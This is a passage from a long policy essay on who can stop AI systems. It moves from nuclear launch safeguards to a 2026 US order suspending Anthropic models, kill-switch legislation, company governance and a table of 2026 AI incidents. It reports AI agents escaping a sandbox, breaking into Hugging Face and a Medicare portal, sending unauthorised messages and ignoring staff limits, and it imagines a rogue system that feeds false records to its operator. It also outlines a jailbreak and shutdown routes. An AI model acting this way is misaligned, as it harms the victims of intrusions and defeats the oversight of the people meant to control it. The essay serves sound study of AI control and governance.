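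The nuclear strategy expert Bruce Blair was less confident. Wikipedia's *Stanislav Petrov* quotes him as saying that Soviet leaders, told of an attack and given only a couple of minutes, would have decided to retaliate. Podvig knows the Soviet procedures in detail and explains why a single satellite alarm should not have caused a war, but procedures are a less certain guide to what frightened leaders would have done. Podvig himself says nobody knows what would have followed if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

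On Podvig's account, the Soviet Union had something like Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, in which several levels had to agree before anyone could launch. That arrangement makes false alarms less dangerous, provided the levels do not all rely on the same information. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, the officers above him would have received a computer's warning and Petrov's endorsement of it, both based on data from the same satellites. Petrov contributed judgement that the computer lacked. Using it also took courage, because the system's designers were proud that a computer, not a person, assessed the signals.

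### Vasily Arkhipov

In the Cuban missile crisis, the danger came from a commander at sea. On 27 October 1962, American forces were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. They dropped practice depth charges to make it surface, but the crew could not easily tell these from real ones. The submarine had been out of contact since 25 October, and it was extremely hot inside. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, was also on board.

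What happened next is uncertain. The signals intelligence officer Vadim Orlov said in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) that Savitsky shouted that they would blast the Americans, but then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

The National Security Archive (2022), which collects declassified documents, gives a different account, from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine. In his version the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights on and guns firing. Savitsky took this for an attack, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov was still on the conning tower and could see that the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the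 order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Peace News points out that both accounts may be true, because two other crew members remembered that Savitsky also ordered the torpedo prepared before the submarine surfaced, then changed his mind. But none of the men who later described the order had witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. In his only known public account, given in 1997, Arkhipov never mentioned his own role and said only that it soon became clear the plane had fired past the submarine. According to Wikipedia's *Soviet submarine B-59*, other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order.

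Sources disagree about whose consent Savitsky needed to fire. Peace News says that he needed the agreement of both Arkhipov and Maslennikov. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) says that the agreement of the captain and the political officer would normally have been enough, that Maslennikov, the political officer, agreed with the order, and that Arkhipov was on board by coincidence. If that is right, the usual two-person check would have failed, and the presence of an extra officer prevented the launch.

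If Ketov's version is accurate, Arkhipov's being on the tower mattered at least as much as any formal right to refuse. He could see the American signals after Savitsky had turned away from them. Another officer in the control room, hearing the gunfire and the captain's order, might have agreed to fire. Arkhipov was also senior enough to contradict the captain, and the blocked stairway gave him time. Requiring a second person's consent works best when that person has separate information and does not fear the first.

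We also know these stories because they ended well. The cases of Petrov and Arkhipov show that one person's judgement can correct a dangerous mistake by a machine or a colleague, but they give little evidence of how often people get such decisions right. On B-59, the individual discretion that people praise in Arkhipov also nearly led Savitsky to start a nuclear exchange. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that unreliable communications and faulty equipment might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear torpedoes more than once during the crisis.

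### Always and never

Nuclear powers have spent decades trying to make their weapons dependable without making them easy to misuse. The political scientist Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, calls this the always/never dilemma. To deter an attack, a country must always be able to use its weapons when its leader properly orders it, even after a devastating strike. But a weapon must never explode by accident or without authority. Meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet. If a government lets junior commanders fire on their own, an enemy cannot disable its weapons by killing its leaders, but a confused officer might start a war.

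American designers have used several safeguards to ensure that nuclear weapons never go off by accident or without authorisation. Sensors prevent a warhead from exploding unless it has gone through the movements of an intended flight, so dropping it will not set it off. Permissive action links are locks that keep a weapon inert until someone enters the correct code. The two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in each critical step, so nobody can access or launch a weapon alone.

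The two-person rule also makes it more likely that a valid order will not be carried out. If each of two officers has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing to carry out the order, the pair fails nearly 10 per cent of the time. A government can reduce that risk by having several crews, any of which can launch, but this also means more crews that might launch without permission.

The rule restrains the people who handle the weapons, but it does not require anyone to share the decision to use them. In the United States, the president alone has the authority to order a nuclear strike. *Senate Examines Launch Authority* (Reif, 2017) reports that three expert witnesses, including Feaver, told senators that the system already had layers of safeguards and advised caution in changing it. Feaver said that a president would need many people to cooperate, and that their questions would slow the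 process (The Washington Times, 2017). *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused* (PBS, 2017) reports that Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, told the senators that officers could refuse an illegal order. This protection depends on officers recognising an illegal order under pressure and being willing to disobey it, and it would not cover a reckless order that was legal.

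Feaver warns that tight control can backfire, which he calls the paradox of control. When senior commanders impose rules that prevent people below them from doing their jobs, those people find workarounds that the commanders may not know about. He therefore thinks the most valuable reforms give the president and advisers more time to deliberate without making the weapons unusable.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

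Requiring two people to agree before launching a nuclear weapon prevents harm, because the weapon does nothing until somebody launches it. A dangerous AI system may already be running, and will keep doing harm until somebody stops it. If two engineers each recognise 80 per cent of real dangers independently, letting either one stop the system catches 96 per cent of them, while requiring both catches only 64 per cent. The two-person rule is a good model for releasing an AI system or giving it access to new equipment, but a bad one for the emergency stop.

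Unlike a warhead, an AI system can also look for ways around its controls. The OpenAI model that posted its results on GitHub spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox. Feaver's paradox of control concerns people under pressure to get a job done, but an AI system with a task to finish can find the same kind of workaround, and many copies can try at once.

The evidence may be less trustworthy as well. The Soviet satellites misled Petrov by accident, but an AI system that officials suspect of misbehaving may have written the code, logs or summaries they use to investigate it. In the example of the five officials, the shared report would then come from the system itself, and consulting more officials would help only if some of them had evidence the system could not alter.

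Feaver notes that people could have been removed from the launch sequence decades ago, but every generation of strategic leaders has considered this extremely foolish. With AI, replacing people is often the purpose. A company might save time by having one AI system approve another's actions, but two copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, so they could not replace two officers. Decisions about AI may also come up thousands of times a day, too often for a committee to vote on each one. Automatic rules would have to trigger most stops, with people judging only the unusual cases.

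The "always" side of the dilemma also changes, because a country must always be able to launch its weapons, whereas the people responsible for an AI system must always be able to stop it. But an attacker must never be able to stop it. If a hospital relied on AI to protect its computers, an attacker could remove that protection by deceiving the one official allowed to switch it off.

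## When governments can stop an AI system

A mistaken order to stop an AI system can disable a defence, and a US order in June 2026 may have done so. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against helping with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, who used it to find and fix flaws in important software. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both versions to all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality, so it disabled both versions for every customer that night. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government intervention had led a company to suspend general access to a model.

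### The order of 12 June 2026

The dispute began with a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Security researchers call this way of getting around a model's safeguards a jailbreak.

The Commerce Department's letter directing Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 arrived at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. The directive covered foreigners both inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

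Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed who had sent the letter. But the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Officials regularly send such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually about particular buyers, but they had never before sent one that covered every foreigner in the world.

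Anthropic disputed the grounds the same evening. It had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. When the company later tested other models, three less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but it named the models, some of which came from other companies, so the government could have repeated the tests. If the results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other models.

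The government said much less about the danger than about the settlement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA. Some outsiders thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of concern for national security.

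On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" and allowed certain American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, assign staff to help test them, report serious jailbreaks quickly and supply computing power for government research.

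These promises cover far more than fixing one jailbreak. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and might have agreed to much of this anyway, but it negotiated while its best products were off the market. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

### What the order achieved

Another company found the problem, the government heard of it within three days of the release, and the models were off within hours of the letter. If the jailbreak had given the public all of Mythos 5's hacking abilities, that speed could have prevented serious attacks. Briefly stopping a system on thin evidence may be reasonable when the possible harm is large.

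The decision was much weaker. Officials could have run Amazon's prompts on older models to see whether Fable 5 added anything, which should not have taken long. The order was also a poor fit for the danger. Officials were worried about a technique, but they restricted access by nationality, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to identify its users' nationalities. Including Mythos 5 made even less sense on the published evidence, because its users already had permission to do what Fable 5's safeguards blocked, and the order took a defensive tool away from people who were repairing software.

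A narrower order might have required Anthropic to block the technique within a day, or to stop Fable 5 from answering security questions until it could. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would let a company obey a similar order without cutting off every user. But AI companies would then hold identity records for millions of people, which a government could demand for other purposes.

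Reversing the order took 18 days and depended entirely on negotiation. In *The Debate Over xAI's Expansion in Memphis, Two Years In*, Hendrix (2026) reports that the security executive Alex Stamos complained that there had been no written standard, no warning and no procedure for getting the model back. Stamos compared the order to grounding a jet without telling Boeing why. Under the shutdown procedure described earlier, the order would have lapsed on Sunday evening, because no system had escaped its operator's control.

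Anthropic is drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to do, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on added ability if weaker models can do the same. The scale could give officials the standard they lacked in June. But the companies would be writing the scale used to judge them, so a public body should at least approve the thresholds.

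An export order would be a poor way to stop a rogue system. It restricts who may receive a model, but it presumably lets a developer's American staff keep running it inside the company, where a loss of control might start.

### Contracts and requests

The government had already acted against Anthropic that year before issuing the June order. In February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. The Pentagon had wanted permission to use them for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic had asked for exceptions covering autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Kahn explains that this designation required the military to stop using Anthropic's models and barred defence contractors from using them in government work. Anthropic challenged the designation in federal court, and the case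 was still open when the export order arrived.

Forethought had hoped that a supplier's terms of service could restrain a government bent on seizing power. The Pentagon avoided Anthropic's terms by dropping the company, and it also discouraged others from using Anthropic's products. An elected government can fairly argue that a private company should not decide how the army uses lawful tools. But the two uses Anthropic wanted to exclude would help a leader rule without popular support, and other suppliers have now seen that objecting can lose them business.

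The dispute also made the June order harder to trust. Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic because of the dispute. If the government had published its reasons, outsiders could have judged whether officials were protecting the public or continuing the dispute.

Sometimes a request from the government has been enough, without an order. CNA reports that OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, did not mind extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this limited preview "government-mandated", so accounts differ on how free OpenAI was to refuse. A request is quick and flexible, but it gives a court little to review, and a company in a dispute with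 the government may not feel able to decline.

This seems inconsistent with the government's stated policy. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Ten days later the Commerce Department apparently used a licensing law to remove a model from the market, and its secretary later spoke of approving the model's return. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains that the United States has no single, comprehensive federal law on AI. Officials who want to stop a model must therefore use laws written for other purposes or rely on the company to agree.

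Other countries noticed how suddenly they could lose access. Hendrix reports that foreign leaders took the order as a clear sign that they needed alternatives to American technology. If they build their own frontier models, the next American order will protect fewer people, and more developers will be racing each other.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has written its powers into law in advance. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require the company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

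The Commission must state its grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, though it can skip the hearing in an emergency. The company can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts. Under these rules, Anthropic would not have had to guess the reason for the June order and would have had specific claims to answer. The decision could still have been wrong, since the Commission can also misjudge a jailbreak.

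The Commission's authority comes from its control over what companies may sell in Europe. It cannot send officials to switch off a data centre in Texas. The AI Act excludes military and national security uses, and largely excludes models that a company is still testing and has not put on the market. The Commission is therefore better able to deal with a dangerous product than with a dangerous experiment, such as the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

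### Who could stop a system that has escaped

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that a powerful AI system is hard to stop because it runs on many computers at once, so unplugging one would not shut it down. The article also quotes President Trump's remark "We'll have a little gear. Boom," which made stopping a rogue system sound easy.

In October 2026, Colgan and colleagues, a group based mainly at Brown University, asked whether American officials could cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and legally. They rank six possible responses from the most precise to the bluntest, and cutting power is the last.

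| Response | Who can act | What may prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect the system and cancel its access to accounts | Developer, cloud provider | Nobody has a full list of what the system can reach |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
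| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or cannot be reached, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force the network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre landlords | There are many companies to reach, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system is also using machines abroad |

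Private companies control the first four responses. Colgan and colleagues think that if the companies do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. Cutting the electricity is at best a weak fallback, because data centres have their own generators and batteries. In two recent events, this backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power.

Their main example involves a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a data centre. The system breaks into a few hundred organisations and gives the firm false records of its activity, so the firm sees nothing wrong. The model's developer controls neither the adapted version nor the machines it runs on. The data centre's owner could switch the machines off but has no reason to. Power is dispersed here in the most dangerous way, because several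 companies could help to stop the system but none has both the knowledge and the control to do it alone.

The example weakens Leicht's argument that governments can easily control AI because it depends on large data centres. Training a frontier model requires an enormous data centre, but running a finished model takes far less computing power. A rogue system could therefore run in places that are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the data centres capable of training it.

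Colgan and colleagues limit their finding to a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable machines. If a system threatened civilisation, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. If it could move to new machines faster than officials could find it, cutting the power would probably fail however good the law was. Better law would help most between these extremes, when the system can still be switched off in one place and officials still ask for permission.

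### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two American congressmen introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would give the government part of this authority. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

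The bill's thresholds leave large gaps. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Unless revenue from earlier versions counts, the law would not cover a model that is only months old, as Fable 5 was in June. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example would probably earn too little to be covered.

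The bill also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing, and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. But that attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident. That may be soon enough for an investigation, but a rogue system could do its damage well before the deadline.

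The department would have to consult commerce and intelligence officials before giving an order. Those officials are part of the same executive branch, so they would be a weak check on a president who wanted to disable a rival's system.

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a compulsory kill switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. An attacker could misuse the switch, which is a good reason to keep its controls separate from the systems they stop. That risk is a weaker reason to have no switch, because developers already need a way to turn off their own models.

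By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its prospects had improved slightly because House Democrats had elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. He wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in January. In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's proposal or on two other AI bills in the Senate. Democrats will control the next Congress while Trump remains president, so Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) considers the timing and scope of any new law uncertain.

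A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would give the government much more power by permanently banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, altered or made inoperative, and that companies would need its permission to develop advanced models. Work on those models would stop until the department had its staff and safety rules in place. Such a department would be close to the central authority that Bostrom's argument supports. The bill would cover dangerous training that the Kill Switch Act misses, but it would also let one department decide whether an entire industry could operate. The House and Senate versions are both in committee.

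### California's proposal

In November, a four-member panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom proposed giving California, where several of the largest AI companies are based, the power to shut down AI systems. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that state officials could order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency.

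The advantage of letting the company act first is that its engineers usually know the system best. But a company may promise to fix the problem and then spend days trying, without ever refusing outright. The law would need to set a limit on how long officials must wait, which might be minutes for a system that is attacking hospitals.

Other recommendations would help officials discover a problem in time. Companies would have 48 hours to report critical safety incidents, down from 15 days under current state law. The state might assign auditors to developers, which now hire their own. Rif Saurous, who works for the auditing organisation METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The panel would also let the government limit the use of AI to design AI. This power could apply before a model reached any customer.

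The proposal is not yet law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". California could order a company based there to act, but its officials could not enter a data centre in another state.

Congress could also stop California from going ahead. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on the oversight of advanced AI, would bar states from adding substantive duties in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published a summary of a version that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that the text of this version had not appeared a week later. If the original wording became law without a federal shutdown power,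 officials could have less information about emerging dangers and still no clear authority to respond.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's own answer is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force he announced on 4 October and named using his preferred term for AI. Its task includes coordinating the federal government's efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that it answers to the president and his chief of staff.

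The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until about 12 February 2027 to produce a report. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report will cover AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Under the charter, the Force will reportedly also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The Force can recommend such a law, but the published accounts don't show that it has the power to stop a model.

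The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force have warned companies that late reports and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". The warning builds on a voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and that its first official meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Trahan has objected that the Force lacks a durable strategy backed by congressional authority.

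Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and one of the Force's vice chairs, was assigned to build a system for companies to report incidents. A single place to send warnings could prevent delays when nobody knows whom to call. But Kahn names Michael among the officials who had publicly attacked Anthropic and its executives. A company that expects hostile treatment has a reason to report as little as it can. An independent civilian agency would probably receive fuller reports, especially if it could not use them to favour one supplier over another.

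The Justice Department has set up a separate Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate its own cases and deal with Clayton's group. Under the task force's founding memorandum, the department's lawyers are to notify it, when asked, before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. The National Law Review expects this to slow investigations. Advance notice could prevent offices from pursuing conflicting cases, but it would also let senior political appointees learn early of an investigation into a company they favoured or disliked. If a model became dangerous before Congress acted, officials would still have to ask the company to stop it, go to court or write another letter like the one of 12 June.

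## When AI companies must stop themselves

An order to stop a model works only if someone inside the company has the authority to carry it out. In most of the 2026 incidents there was no order, and the companies' own engineers, executives and directors decided whether a test, training run or release went ahead.

### Who can halt a model

At OpenAI, staff on call can end a test, and executives can pause training or shelve a product. Peters reports in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that the company's Safety and Security Committee became an independent committee of the board with the authority to delay launches. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), the committee has the final say on new models, including Astra, the flagship OpenAI released in September.

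The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business. Under a reorganisation in October 2025, the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, although the two boards began with almost the same members. Delaware's attorney general allowed the reorganisation on the understanding that the committee could halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds permitted it. The attorney general therefore has some grounds to object if OpenAI weakens the committee.

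A committee with power only over releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the committee would never have reviewed it.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explains why he joined the committee in September. A computer scientist, he helped to develop a leading method of training language models at OpenAI, then left in 2021 to study whether AI systems might endanger their makers. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, and does not think OpenAI or its competitors are on track to bring that risk down to an acceptable level. Someone with those views seems more likely than most directors to block a release. He also wants outsiders to judge developers by behaviour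 they can verify, which is difficult when a committee works in private. As of 10 September, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had not commented publicly on the year's incidents.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. But the trust does not approve individual models. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether safeguards were adequate, then shared their decision with the board and the trust. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

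Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controlling shareholder. He owns a minority of the company but holds a majority of the votes because most of his shares carry ten votes each. The directors can object to a release, but he can replace them.

Suppose safety staff at each company find that a finished model sometimes ignores instructions to stop, and that fixing it would take six months and cost billions of dollars in lost sales. At Meta, Zuckerberg could accept the delay without fearing that investors would dismiss him, but if he refused it, nobody inside the company could overrule him. At Anthropic, if the chief executive refused the delay, the directors would have to overrule or replace him. OpenAI's committee could block the release without replacing the chief executive, so its arrangement is the least disruptive way to stop a release, provided the committee is willing to do it.

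### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors have once used their power to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 they removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave staff and investors few details. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

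A review by the law firm WilmerHale later concluded that the directors had the right to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it. It also concluded that they had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model, but better evidence that directors, like rulers, depend on other people's cooperation. The employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares depended on the company's survival.

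The committee can delay a release, so directors can intervene without removing a popular leader, which gives staff less reason to revolt. However, there is no well-known case of the committee blocking a release that Altman wanted.

OpenAI has reorganised the staff who would warn the committee. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that the head of safety systems resigned in early July, after the company merged its safety and research teams under one vice president. The chief research officer told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI also disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains. Safety staff who work closely with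 researchers may hear of problems sooner, but a manager responsible for both research and safety also has a reason to keep the research moving.

### Breaches and halts in 2026

The table lists the year's main incidents and pauses. OpenAI's dates come from its technical report on the Hugging Face incident and its later statements, including *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its own breaches on 30 July, as Anadolu Agency reported, and described its pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

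| Dates in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed or decided | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to 30 July | Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests | Anthropic disclosed the breaches | Up to four months before disclosure |
| 18 June to 10 September | An AI agent got into a Medicare portal | The developer reported it to Australia | 12 weeks from access to report |
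| 27 June to 5 July | Suspicious activity in an OpenAI security test set off an alert | On-call staff let the test run; responders took the compromised service offline after a second alert | 8 days |
| 11 to 16 July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July | 2 days to cut them off, 3 more to disclose |
| 19 to 21 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, began stopping the test and told the public the next day | 1 day from alert to connection, 9 from the break-in |
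| 20 to 29 July | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives | OpenAI | 9 days to reach the last copy it found |
| July to 28 August | OpenAI paused some training and held back its largest planned run | OpenAI | 2 weeks for models meant for release; longer for the largest run |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training | Anthropic | Several weeks for the training |
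| 20 September to 23 October | A research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | OpenAI resumed on 1 October and announced it on 23 October | 11-day pause, then 22 days before the announcement |
| 28 September | News emerged that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI decided; The Wall Street Journal reported it | Unknown |

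After the July attack, developers searched their old records and found incidents that nobody had noticed at the time, so some of these intervals include time before the developer knew about the incident. Twelve weeks is a long time for Australia to wait for news about a Medicare portal, but the delay does not prove that the developer hid anything.

### How quickly the companies stopped

OpenAI could stop its agents without a vote or court order. On 20 July, within about a day of the alert, its responders were ending the active tests and had blocked new ones. No regulator could have done this as quickly without the company's help.

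But OpenAI had the same power on 27 June, when its on-call staff advised against stopping the test. Another 23 days passed before it realised its agents were involved in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Having one organisation in command made the halt fast once somebody decided on it, but didn't ensure that the decision came in time.

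A complete halt also took longer than the first day suggested. By 23 July OpenAI's staff believed they had shut down all work on that family of research models. OpenAI says they then found another copy, still in light use, and shut it down on 29 July. Even a company that controls all the machines involved may not know everything that is running on them.

In June, OpenAI's staff needed a reason to stop the test, but the company has since made pausing the default when they are unsure about a serious security alarm. Its new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it calls the safety, security and research teams. They have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

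That rule is sensible for work that the company can easily restart, but OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it relies on adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. The published rule does not specify what happens if the three teams disagree, or whether an executive can overrule a pause.

The longer pauses were more selective. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many projects involving Astra were still waiting for safer computers in mid-August. Few outsiders would have known which of these projects could safely restart, so it was also hard for them to tell whether OpenAI had restarted them too soon.

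### Who saw the harm first

Hugging Face cut off the agents six days before OpenAI's alert. Philipp Dubach's blog summary of Hugging Face's timeline says the company recovered records of 17,613 actions, beginning on 9 July. It did not know whose agents they were. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had already gone to law enforcement.

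On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had exposed any of OpenAI's data. Three days later, the companies compared their findings. OpenAI had recovered stolen Hugging Face credentials from its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

If the companies had compared this evidence on 17 July, OpenAI might have stopped the test before its agents gained control of one of its research clusters on 19 July. Neither investigation was complete by then, so comparing it earlier might have achieved nothing. Still, a single reporting system like the one described earlier could have combined their evidence if it had also accepted reports from victims.

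Insiders sometimes saw the problem first. A team at OpenAI noticed the agents' unauthorised messages in late May, weeks before anyone at Hugging Face could have. OpenAI's internal tests also showed that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits that staff had set. Hugging Face had the better view only after the trouble spread outside OpenAI.

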